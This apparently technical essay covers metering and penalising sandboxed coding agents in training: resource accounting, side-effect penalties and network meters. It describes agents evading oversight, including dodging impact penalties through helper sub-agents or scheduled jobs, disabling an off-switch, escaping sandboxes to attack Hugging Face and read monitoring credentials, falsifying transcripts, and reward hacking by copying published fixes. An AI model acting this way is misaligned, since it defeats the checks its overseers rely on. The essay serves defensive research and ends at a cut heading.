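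If an episode ends before the third step, a gigabyte could go uncharged. To prevent this, the trainer can force the data onto the disk before reading the counter, or add the amount that the kernel reports as modified but not yet written.

Linux can charge delayed writes to the right group on only five file systems, including the widely used ext4 and XFS. On any other, it charges them all to the root group, which covers the whole machine. Heo also warns that when several groups write to one file at the same time, the kernel is likely to charge a significant part of the writing to the wrong group. Giving each sandbox its own writable disk with a supported file system avoids both problems.

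### Elapsed time, processor time and memory over time

Charging for "time" can mean three things. Elapsed time is ordinary clock time. Processor time is the total time that all processors spend on the agent's work. Memory over time is the amount of memory the agent holds multiplied by how long it holds it, so two gigabytes held for three minutes count as six gigabyte-minutes.

The table compares four invented jobs on a machine with 64 processors.

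| Job | Elapsed minutes | Processor-minutes | Gigabyte-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 processes calculate for a minute, with 0.1 GB each | 1 | 64 | 6.4 |
| One process does the same work in sequence, with 0.1 GB | 64 | 64 | 6.4 |
| One process waits an hour with 2 GB loaded | 60 | about 0 | 120 |
| One process calculates for a minute with 8 GB loaded | 1 | 1 | 8 |

A charge for elapsed time is the same for the 64 parallel processes as for the single process in the last row. A charge for processor time corrects that, but it is zero for an hour's idle waiting, even though nobody else can use the two gigabytes. A charge for memory over time covers the wait, but it is lower for the 64 processes than for the last job, which did a sixty-fourth of the calculation. It is also no lower for finishing in one minute instead of 64. A trainer who cares about speed, calculation and memory needs all three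 measures.

The number of processors in the sandbox limits how far an agent can exploit a charge based on elapsed time. On two processors, the 64 processes would take 32 minutes rather than one, so starting more processes than there are processors gains the agent nothing.

On real agent platforms, memory tends to run out before processor time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a machine with 128 gigabytes could hold only 32 to 64 agents if it set aside enough memory for each one's peak, and that those agents would use less than 36% of its processor capacity. On DSec, about 90% of sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, but they keep their memory while they wait for the model to reply. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Charging a high price for processor time and nothing for memory would therefore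 bill agents for the resource these platforms have in surplus.

Peak memory is easier to read than memory over time, but charging for it can produce a much higher bill. In the most extreme task that Zheng and colleagues measured, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes but averaged only 264. If that task had lasted ten minutes, the bill would cover about 41 gigabyte-minutes at the peak rate of use, compared with about 2.6 at the average. Charging for the peak makes sense if the platform has to keep that much memory free for the whole episode. If other sandboxes can use the memory when the task doesn't need it, the average is closer to the real cost.

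Tests on DSec also show that peak memory and memory held over time can change separately. One change to the platform let sandboxes share cached files and cut peak memory by 40.2%. Another returned unused memory to the machine sooner, which reduced memory held over time by 21.2% but left the peak almost unchanged. An agent charged for peak memory would therefore get almost no reward for learning to release memory promptly.

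Linux reports current and peak memory but not the total over time, so the trainer has to take regular samples and add them up. Zheng and colleagues sampled once a second and saw memory change by as much as 2.9 gigabytes between samples. Misjudging the timing of one such jump by a full second would change the total by about 0.05 gigabyte-minutes, or about 2% in the ten-minute example.

The charge can also depend on where memory is measured. Many DSec sandboxes are microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. When a program inside one frees memory, the virtual machine may keep it instead of returning it to the host. A meter on the host would then keep charging for memory the agent had already freed, while a meter inside the virtual machine would show the drop.

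Elapsed time also includes interruptions the agent didn't cause. DSec pauses sandboxes when the training job that uses them loses its GPUs to other work. It pauses a container by freezing its processes. Linux records how long a group of processes stays frozen, so the trainer can subtract that time. For a microVM, DSec saves a snapshot, ends the process and starts a new one later. If the new process's counters start at zero, the trainer has to add the earlier readings, or the agent won't be charged for what it used before the pause. Even without pauses, measured time varies by chance, which adds noise to any charge based on it.

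### Sub-agents and calls to other models

An agent can also hand work to another agent. When Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5, calls to sub-agents took about 18 seconds on average and made up 17.3% of the time spent on tools. GLM-4.7-Flash did almost everything through shell commands. A bill that left out sub-agents would favor whichever model delegated more.

A sub-agent uses resources by running commands and generating text. If it runs its commands in the main agent's sandbox, they fall under the same control group, and the existing counters cover them. Its text generation usually happens on other machines, so the control group records little more than a process waiting for a reply. Tokens therefore need a separate ledger that covers the main agent, its sub-agents and any agents they start.

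A script can call a model without starting a sub-agent. Suppose an agent writes a short program that sends 500 questions to a commercial model and prints a one-line summary of the answers. The agent's own token count rises only by the length of the program and the summary, and the program uses little processor time because it spends nearly all its time waiting. Unless someone counts the other model's tokens, the agent can use a lot of computation this way without being charged for it.

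The trainer could close this gap by blocking direct connections to model providers and sending all permitted calls through a gateway, a server that forwards requests and records their tokens under the right episode. DSec's network rules, which allow or refuse connections to particular addresses, could enforce the block. In DSec's latest setup, the program that runs the agent's loop is also inside the sandbox. The gateway might therefore receive the agent's ordinary turns and its scripts' extra calls from the same place, but the trainer needs only their total for the bill.

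The agent might instead download a small model and run it inside the sandbox. No token counter would record the model's output, but the control group would record the processor time and memory it uses, which is one advantage of metering both tokens and the sandbox.

The simplest approach in training is to charge the main agent and its sub-agents as one family. If the trainer scored a sub-agent on its own bill, the sub-agent could lower that bill by returning half-finished work for the main agent to complete. Scoring every agent on the family's total removes that incentive, but a frugal sub-agent can then receive a low score because another agent was wasteful. Separate records for each agent would help the trainer find the waste, even if the training score used only the total.

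### Quotas inside quotas

When sub-agents have their own sandboxes, a single control group on one machine can't cover them all. DSec organises resources across the whole platform by giving each project a quota. An authorised user, agent or agent program can create a project inside another and give it part of the parent's quota. A child project's quota can't exceed its parent's, and nobody can grant a permission they don't have. Projects can nest several levels deep, so an agent could pass a share of its quota to a sub-agent, which could pass on a smaller share.

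Limiting each child project doesn't limit their combined use. Suppose a parent has a quota of 100 processors and creates four children with 60 each. Every child is below the parent's limit, but together they could use 240. The TokenOps bug described earlier was similar, because two agents could each spend the full shared budget. Huang and colleagues say that a parent delegates "part of" its quota, which suggests that the quota is divided, but they don't explain how the platform adds up use by projects with the same parent.

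Linux counts everything a child group uses towards its parent's limit as well as its own, so it can let the children's limits add up to more than the parent's. If the parent's limit is 100, four children can each have a limit of 60 and still never use more than 100 between them. Each child can use spare capacity when the others are idle, which fixed quotas of 25 would prevent.

A bill should likewise record a sub-agent's usage on that sub-agent's account and on the account of every agent above it, up to the one that started the episode. The trainer then charges only the top account, so that no usage is charged twice.

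### Work done by shared services

Some of an agent's resource use occurs in services shared by many agents, most commonly caches. When one sandbox reads a file for the first time, DSec fetches the data from a central store and keeps a copy on the local machine. Other sandboxes on that machine can then read the copy, so only the first one causes any network or disk traffic.

Suppose eight attempts at a task run on one machine, and each needs the same two gigabytes of libraries. At a charge of 0.01 per gigabyte fetched, the first attempt is charged 0.02 and the others nothing, because the libraries are already on the machine. If all eight solve the task and their bills are otherwise equal, the usual calculation, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, gives the first attempt a score of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4. Training then discourages what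 the first attempt did, even though the others did the same.

Sharing of this kind is limited on DSec. In a typical job, the median container image (the package of files a sandbox starts from) is used by three containers, and the median microVM image by only one. The platform also chooses machines partly at random, so an attempt may or may not run on one that already has a copy. The most practical answer is to leave files the trainer supplied out of the bill, because the agent didn't choose them. For files the agent chooses, the trainer could charge for the data the agent requests, whether or not a copy is already nearby.

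A service can also do work that never appears on the agent's account. DSec records the output of commands so that users can collect it later. One agent ran `yes`, a Unix program that prints the same line until stopped, and the recorder saved tens of gigabytes of output. `yes` uses processor time but hardly any memory, and it doesn't write to the disk itself. If the recorder and the agent's commands are in different control groups, the disk writes are charged to the recorder's group.

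In the design by Banga and colleagues, a service could switch to a customer's container while working for that customer. Under this design, the recorder would charge its memory and processor time to the agent whose output it was saving. Linux control groups don't offer a good equivalent, because they let threads of the same process belong to different groups for processor time but not for memory or disk use. Moving the whole process back and forth is slow, and the memory it already holds stays charged to the old group.

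A platform could instead run a separate recorder for each sandbox and put it in a group under the sandbox's own group. The recorder's disk writes would then count towards the agent's total. If one recorder has to serve many sandboxes, it can count the bytes it saves for each command and report them to the ledger. This is easy to add to a recorder because it already has to track whose output it is saving. Operators would have to build a similar count into other shared services, such as a database.

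A charge also comes too late to protect other users from runaway output, because training adjusts the model only after the episode ends. A limit on the output saved from each command would stop the disk from filling up. The agent should still be charged for the bytes below the limit, or it could use the saved output as free storage.

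## Charging for changes left in the sandbox

To charge an agent for both the resources it uses and the changes it leaves in the sandbox, the trainer has to measure the two separately. Resource use can be added up from counters for processor time and disk traffic, which only go up. An agent that compiles a program for an hour and then deletes the result has still used the hour, even if the sandbox ends up exactly as it began. But these counters don't measure what the agent changed, and deleting the only copy of a database may take only a few milliseconds of processor time. To find such changes, the trainer has to compare the sandbox with some other state.

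The two charges also have different purposes. Processor time costs money in every episode. But trainers usually throw a sandbox away afterwards, so a ruined settings file inside it harms nobody. Charging for the file teaches the agent to avoid such damage when it later works on machines that people keep. The damage doesn't appear on any invoice, so the trainer has to estimate how much harm a similar change would do on a real machine.

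### Comparing the sandbox before and after

Sandbox files often come in layers. On DeepSeek's platform, according to Huang and colleagues, a container starts from a base image combined with extra layers for the task's workspace and tools. A typical layered file system never alters the layers it starts from. It puts an empty, writable layer on top, which works like this:

1. When a program creates a file, the file goes into the top layer.
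2. When a program edits an existing file, the system copies the whole file into the top layer and changes the copy.
3. When a program deletes an existing file, the system puts a marker in the top layer that hides the original.

At the end of the episode, the top layer lists the files that have changed. Its size is a poor measure of how much changed, because editing one letter of a one-gigabyte file adds a one-gigabyte copy to the layer. To measure the change, the trainer has to compare each copy with its original.

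The trainer can get similar information by taking a snapshot (a saved copy of the disk) before the episode and another after it, then comparing them file by file.

Neither method records everything that happened. A file that the agent created and then deleted usually leaves no trace. If the agent edited a file and then restored it, the copy may stay in the top layer, which shows that something opened the file, but the copy matches the original.

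Files also don't show what running programs hold in memory. Suppose an agent turns off the password check in a web server's settings, restarts the server, and then restores the settings file. The file is the same as before, but the server read its settings when it started, so it accepts any password until the next restart.

The trainer can also list the running programs before shutting them down, which would show that the server had restarted but not which settings it was using. A virtual machine's snapshot can include its memory, but memory changes constantly even on an idle machine, so comparing it byte by byte would mostly show irrelevant differences. The trainer would learn more by testing what the server does, for example by trying to log in with a wrong password.

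### Why counting changes fails

Suppose an agent has to fix how a web application displays dates. It corrects one line and compiles the application, which leaves 4,000 new files totaling 600 megabytes in a build directory. To avoid logging in during its tests, it also changes `check_password = true` to `false` in the settings and leaves it that way. This last change is a side effect, a change the agent caused that the task did not call for.

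At 0.001 per megabyte, the trainer charges 0.60 for the build directory and almost nothing for the password change. At 0.0001 per changed file, the charges are 0.40 for the build directory and 0.0001 for the password change. Raising the price doesn't help, because charging 0.1 for the password change would take a price of 0.1 per file, and the charge for the build directory would then be 400.

If the trainer left the whole build directory out of the comparison, an agent could, without being charged, alter the compiled program that people will run. It would be safer to exempt only the build files that match what the trainer gets by compiling the source again.

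*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) also discusses two methods for specifying which changes matter. In the first, by Zhang and others, the agent may change some features of its environment, and a supervisor answers questions about changing the rest. The second, by Shah and others, assumes that people have already arranged the starting state to suit themselves. Krakovna and colleagues object that neither method is general, because both need the environment to be described as a set of features.

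That is less of a problem in a sandbox, where files already have names, locations and permissions. A trainer could set a low price for creating files in the project folder, a higher one for altering files that were already there, and the highest for changing security settings. Someone would still have to write a price list for each kind of task, and it would cover only the harms they had thought of.

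### Three baselines

The comparison also needs a baseline, the state with which the trainer compares the actual state to decide what the agent changed. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- The starting state is the state of the sandbox when the episode began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the sandbox would be in now if the agent had done nothing all along.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the sandbox would be in if the agent had done everything up to its last action, and then nothing instead of that action. The trainer makes this comparison after every action and adds up the charges.

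The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*.

Suppose a folder in the sandbox contains one order file and 20 old logs, and a scheduled clean-up job will empty it after ten minutes. The agent's task is to save the order file, so it moves the file to another folder. The table counts the changes for this plan and two worse ones. A moved file counts as one change, and each stepwise comparison continues until after the clean-up.

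| What the agent does | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the order file | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves the order file, then disables the clean-up job | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Moves the order file, then deletes it after the clean-up | 21 | 0 | 2 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is charged for the 20 logs that the clean-up job deleted. It can avoid most of that charge by disabling the job, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the logs disappear whether or not the agent acts. But the order file would have disappeared too, so the agent can reduce its charge to zero by deleting the file it has just saved, which they call offsetting. With the stepwise baseline, the plan that does what the user wanted has the lowest charge of the three.

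All three baselines charge for saving the file, which the agent had to do. Krakovna and colleagues accept charges for necessary changes, which they compare to breaking eggs for an omelette, and rely on the task reward to outweigh them. Like a start-up charge, the charge for a change that every successful attempt has to make doesn't affect how those attempts compare.

### How the baselines performed

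Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small game boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned from tables of values and were not language models. A score of 1 meant the best behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour the test was designed to expose.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. With no penalty for side effects, it scored 0.8. When it was penalised for lost or changed options relative to the starting state, it took the sushi off the belt to stop the person eating it and scored 0. When the penalty was measured against either inaction baseline instead, it scored close to 1.

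In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline prevented this.

In both gridworlds, an agent trained without a penalty behaved fairly well, but one trained with a badly chosen penalty learned to do harm. A trainer who adds a charge for state changes should therefore check for new bad behaviour as well as fewer changes.

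### Choosing a baseline for a sandbox

Offsetting is a smaller danger when success and state are checked at the same time. In the vase gridworld, the agent had already received its reward when it put the vase back. An agent in a sandbox usually gets its success score at the end, so deleting the order file would make it fail. The danger remains for anything the success check doesn't cover. If the agent has to fix a bug and write a test for it, but the trainer checks only the fix, the agent can reduce its charge by deleting the test.

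The stepwise baseline can charge an agent for cleaning up, a disadvantage that matters more in a sandbox. If the trainer simply counts changes, creating a temporary file is one change and deleting it is another, so an agent that cleans up is charged twice as much as one that leaves the file behind. With the inaction baseline, cleaning up removes the charge. The inaction baseline is therefore probably better for tasks that the trainer scores at the end.

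A trainer can find the inaction state by running a second copy of the sandbox without the agent for the same length of time. Idle copies may differ in details such as the times in their logs, so the trainer can run several and ignore whatever varies between them. The stepwise baseline needs a new pair of copies after every command, which adds a lot of storage and running time.

Those copies also have to keep running, because some effects take time to appear. Suppose the agent moves a valuable file into the folder that the clean-up job is about to empty. The file still exists right after the move, so an immediate comparison wouldn't show the loss. Once the file is gone, the stepwise baseline treats its absence as normal, because doing nothing at that point wouldn't bring it back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore continue both versions of events with no further actions and compare them at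 every later step. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later moment, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards.

Doing nothing isn't always neutral, either. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the stepwise baseline doesn't charge it for spilling coffee in the car. The same problem arises in a sandbox if the agent maintains a server that will fail without attention. The researchers suggest comparing with a sensible default, such as following the road, but admit that such a default is hard to define for every task.

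### Charging for lost options

Krakovna and colleagues also offer an alternative to counting differences. Their measure, relative reachability, is based on how much harder it has become to reach other states. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state two steps away has a reachability of about 0.98, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, reachability depends only on the chance of ever getting from x to y.

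The penalty is then

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here sₜ is the actual state at time t, s′ₜ is the baseline state, S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of those states. For each state s in S, the sum adds any drop in reachability compared with the baseline and ignores any increase. The agent's total reward at each step is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight on lost options, much as λ sets the weight on the bill.

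Suppose the agent deletes a file that it could restore from a backup in two steps. The original state now has a reachability of 0.98 instead of 1, a loss of 0.02. Without a backup, the loss is 1. The penalty is the average of such losses over all states.

Earlier methods measured only how hard it was to get back to the baseline. They penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one, because the baseline is out of reach either way. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box into a corner is quicker but leaves it stuck, while pushing it aside keeps more options open. The agent scored 0 with no penalty or with the earlier measure, and close to 1 with relative reachability, whichever baseline was used.

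However, relative reachability charges too little for the password change. Changing `false` back to `true` takes one step, so the agent loses almost no options and is charged almost nothing. The formula measures how hard a change is to undo, but this change is dangerous because it may go unnoticed. The measure works better for the build directory, which the agent can easily delete, and for a deleted file that has no backup.

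It is also impractical to calculate exactly, because that requires working out the reachability between every pair of states. A sandbox with just 40 files, each either present or absent, has about 1.1 trillion states. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation isn't feasible for anything more complex than a gridworld, and suggest using representative states instead.

### Charging for changed abilities

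Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, charges an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The designer supplies these goals as extra reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent isn't trying to maximise. In the 2019 version, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

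The action ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The vertical bars make the penalty cover gains as well as losses. The sum runs over all the extra goals.

To keep the result from depending on the units of these rewards, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the same goals. The agent's reward becomes

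R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the price.

Suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of two extra goals if it did nothing. An action that reduces the first to 4 and raises the second to 13 has a penalty of 6 + 3 = 9. This is divided by the scale, 20, and multiplied by the default λ of 0.67, so the agent's reward falls by about 0.30.

Penalising an agent for becoming more capable can discourage it from resisting shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent that is about to be shut down disables its off-switch and so keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal. If the designer penalised only losses of ability, the agent would incur no penalty for disabling the switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want. In a sandbox, installing a useful tool would increase the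 charge.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, using 30 random goals. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet moving towards someone. A version of the agent that could predict the results of its actions passed all five tests, but it failed the off-switch and pallet tests when it used the starting state as its baseline. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests.

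Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an action that damages one goal tends to affect many others. They attribute most of their method's advantage over relative reachability to the choice of baseline and the penalty on gains, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices.

The experiments also show that weighting the penalty too heavily stops useful work. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the extra goals and the penalty equalled the scale. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finished. The trainer of a sandboxed agent should make sure that ending the episode doesn't itself count as a large change.

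### SafeLife

SafeLife is a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. About six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife.

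The agent had only one extra goal. It first explored at random, and a small neural network learned to summarise what the agent saw as a single number, which became the goal's reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that goal before training with the penalty. This version averages the penalty over the extra goals and leaves out the scale.

The task's rewards did not depend on green cells, so the experimenters measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those cells. They compared the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent (the inaction baseline). They also trained an agent with a penalty based on a rough count of the cells that differed from the start.

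| Task | Side effects with attainable utility preservation, as a share of those with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty | Penalty for counting changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, lower reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, lower reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, lower reward |
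| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The last column compares counting changes with attainable utility preservation, a more sophisticated method. Counting did better here than in the password example. In all three tasks where the environment didn't change on its own, it matched or beat attainable utility preservation on side effects, though with some loss of reward. Turner and colleagues explain that in those tasks the number of changed cells was closely related to the damage to green cells. That relation is much weaker in a software project, because a build can create thousands of harmless files. When new cells appeared at random, the agent penalised for every difference from the starting state mostly wandered about.

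The agents mostly ran in the environments they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. A high enough penalty made the agent stop moving. These results show that a penalty can reduce side effects without always reducing reward, but not how a language model would respond to one.

Neither version of the method would penalize the password change much. Turner and colleagues show that the penalty is small for actions that are easy to reverse. A trainer who wants to penalize the change has to test the final state directly. For example, the trainer could check that the server refuses a wrong password, that the project's other tests still pass, and that existing data is still readable. These checks resemble a set of extra goals, but they measure what works now rather than what the agent could make work. They can also give the right result for the build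 directory, since thousands of harmless files don't make any check fail.

### The second agent

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection, that an agent might build a second agent to do the work. His post *Appendix* describes a robot whose goal is to press a button at the far end of a long corridor. Teleporters along the corridor would let the robot go anywhere, so a penalty on gaining abilities makes it zigzag to keep its distance from them. But it could build a second robot to walk straight to a teleporter and press the button, while the first robot stands still and its penalty stays at zero.

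In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) examines each baseline in turn. With the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing gets no penalty, because its action and the baseline action are the same. It could be penalised only for building the second agent, and it can avoid even that penalty by programming the second agent to wait for two turns. During those turns, the first agent can pursue its extra goals just as well as before, so the measured change is zero.

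Comparing later moments makes this harder. In one variant, the designer predicts what would happen if the first agent followed some fixed policy for a while. The second agent can behave well whenever the first follows that policy, and do as it likes otherwise. This trick fails if the fixed policy is to do nothing, because the first agent really is doing nothing, but the comparison then becomes much like the inaction baseline.

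The inaction baseline blocks some of these plans, such as building a helper that leaves the first agent less able to pursue the extra goals. But a helper can still go where the first agent would be penalised for going, because the penalty covers only what the first agent could achieve. This works only if the first agent gives up some control over the helper. If it could order the helper to pursue an extra goal, that would count as its own ability.

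Armstrong concludes that the objection is more serious for attainable utility preservation than for relative reachability. Relative reachability is meant to preserve options, and with the inaction baseline it still does so when the agent has a helper. Attainable utility preservation is also meant to limit the agent's power, and a helper largely removes that limit.

He admits that a realistic helper would have to satisfy many conditions at once, especially if there are many extra goals. He replies that the helper only has to bring the penalty below what the first agent would otherwise incur, not to zero. His argument consists of worked examples with supporting mathematics, not an experiment in which an agent learned to do this.

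Turner called the problem the main open challenge for such penalties, but compared it to a design fault that someone might fix. Another commenter argued that a reliable penalty would have to depend on details of the particular environment, just as people consider the details when they decide whether a parent is responsible for a child's actions. Turner disagreed and said simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

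The commenter's suggestion looks more practical in a sandbox. Armstrong doubts that a designer can say in advance what counts as a second agent, since even a rolling boulder could do the job, but an operating system already records which processes the agent started, and the trainer can charge for them together. The final comparison of files is also the same whoever changed them. If a background process deletes a database before the episode ends, the database is missing from the final state, and the agent is charged as if it had deleted the database itself.

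That answer doesn't cover changes that happen after the trainer's comparison. An agent could leave a job scheduled for the next day, or a script that a colleague will run next week. The script is more like Armstrong's boulder than a second agent, because it does nothing until someone else starts it. The comparison would show a new file but not what the file will do. A trainer could keep the finished sandbox running and move its clock forward to trigger scheduled jobs, but couldn't try everything a future user might do.

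The objection is also more realistic than it was in 2020. Coding agents already routinely start sub-agents, so a model in training could come across a way to shift changes to a sub-agent even if it doesn't understand the penalty.

### Side-effect penalties for language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, score each action. The penalty for action a is

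Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is the default action. The system picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own score for the action.

After each action, the system also adjusts the price, λ, by adding η × (ℓ − α). Here ℓ is the harm it observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises when the observed harm is above α and falls when it is below. In tests on a modified version of SWE-bench, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the experimenters had set up to misbehave, and the rate of violations stayed close to the target.

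This method chooses between actions while the agent is working, and it compares the overseers' scores rather than the contents of a sandbox. It doesn't train the agent on a state comparison, so the tests don't show what a language model would learn if it were penalized for every change it left behind.

An overseer could still help set the charges by reading the list of changed files. It could recognise that turning off a password check is dangerous and leaving a build directory behind is not, which no count of files or bytes can do. But using its score as a training charge would also reward the agent for changes that look harmless to the overseer. The trainer would need to keep some direct tests that don't depend on the overseer's opinion, such as the attempt to log in with a wrong password.

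## Charging for network traffic and effects on outside systems

A trainer can save a copy of a sandbox before an episode, but not a copy of the internet. However, an agent has to send data to another computer to affect it, so the trainer can record the traffic on the sandbox's network connection during the episode. Charges for traffic and for outside effects have to start from that record.

### What a boundary meter records

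A boundary meter counts traffic as it enters and leaves the sandbox. For each connection, it can log the destination, start time, duration and bytes sent in each direction. The traffic-blocking program on DeepSeek's platform is already placed where it could do this. According to Huang and colleagues, the program filters by address, port and protocol, and the training code can change the permitted destinations when a task moves to a new stage.

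Websites encrypt most of their traffic, so a simple counter might show that an agent was connected to a code-hosting site for three seconds and sent two kilobytes, but not whether it read a page or deleted a project. To see individual requests, the trainer has to send the traffic through a proxy, a server that can decrypt, record and forward each request.

| Record | Destination and duration | Bytes | Individual requests | Changes made outside |
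|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter at the sandbox's connection | Yes | Yes | Not if encrypted | No |
| Decrypting proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what the reply reveals |
| The outside service's own log | Only the sender's address | Usually | Yes | Often |

The meter should also log failed connections. An agent that tries 200 internal addresses and gets no answer moves almost no data and changes nothing, but the trainer would want to know about it.

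### Keeping the meter out of reach

Programs often find a proxy through settings inside the sandbox, which an agent can change. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, therefore enforces its network rules at the network layer, outside the sandbox. The rules block everything except a tunnel to the trainer and a package server that requires a login. A meter needs the same protection, because a proxy can't count traffic that bypasses it.

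Liu and colleagues also check that the rules work. When a sandbox starts, it tries to contact three addresses that should be unreachable, and the episode fails if any of them responds. A trainer could test a meter similarly, by sending a known amount of data at the start and checking that the meter records the same amount.

Putting the meter just outside the sandbox may not be enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of the sandboxes where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so they could have altered any meter there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The counts should therefore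 go to a separate machine, and the machine that runs the sandbox shouldn't have any way to change them.

Transcripts of an agent's tool calls cannot replace a meter, because agents can falsify them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the same incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record.

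### Why bytes are a poor guide to harm

The simplest network charge is a price per gigabyte. The table shows three invented cases in which each gigabyte costs 0.1 and solving the task is worth 1.

| What the agent does | Data moved | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the packages a project needs | 2 gigabytes | 0.2 |
| Reads a published fix for the bug it is supposed to solve | 50 kilobytes | 0.000005 |
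| Sends a request that deletes a customer's records | 1 kilobyte | 0.0000001 |

Only the harmless action has a noticeable charge. Charging a flat price per request doesn't solve this either, because in the earlier three-plan example that price fell most heavily on the plan that needed package downloads.

Agents that can reach the internet often read published fixes. SWE-bench Pro is a set of software tasks built from real bugs that programmers have already fixed in public. The coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts at these tasks by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, using an auditing model that read each attempt without knowing whether it had passed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the attempts. In 9%, it found the fix in the project history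 supplied with the task. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the answer rather than worked it out.

Liu and colleagues cite the 57% and 9% as shares of the reward hacks, meaning attempts that earned the score without doing the intended work. But Jain's post gives them as shares of all 731 attempts, so 57% is about 417 attempts.

The company audited one of the models itself, using an automated judge, and Jain says the frequency depended on the prompts. But scores also fell when Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8 dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain doesn't report how much data the agents fetched, but a bug fix is often only a few changed lines in a text file.

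A network meter would miss many of these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues ran 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro with a 27-billion-parameter model that had access to both the repository history and the internet. The agent used an improper shortcut in 19 attempts. It found the fix in the history in 17 of them and fetched source code over the network in 7, sometimes doing both. So at least 12 of the 19 got no source code from the network.

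Training can lead a model to use the offline shortcut in nearly every attempt. In another run, with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts that looked ahead in the project's history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. A network charge would not have applied to these offline lookups. If the trainer charged for web lookups and left the history in place, the charge would encourage the model to use the history instead.

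Charging different prices for different destinations would help with some of this. For example, package downloads could be free and everything else expensive. But Huang and colleagues found agents using package services to search for existing versions of the code they were supposed to write, and at the boundary that could look just like an ordinary installation.

Legitimate traffic can also look suspicious. Liu and colleagues excluded nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified because the tasks' official tests need the internet. Some of these tests send files and login details to a public testing site, and a boundary meter could easily flag this as a leak. To tell the difference, the trainer has to know what the task requires as well as where the traffic went.

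### How the ROME team found the mining

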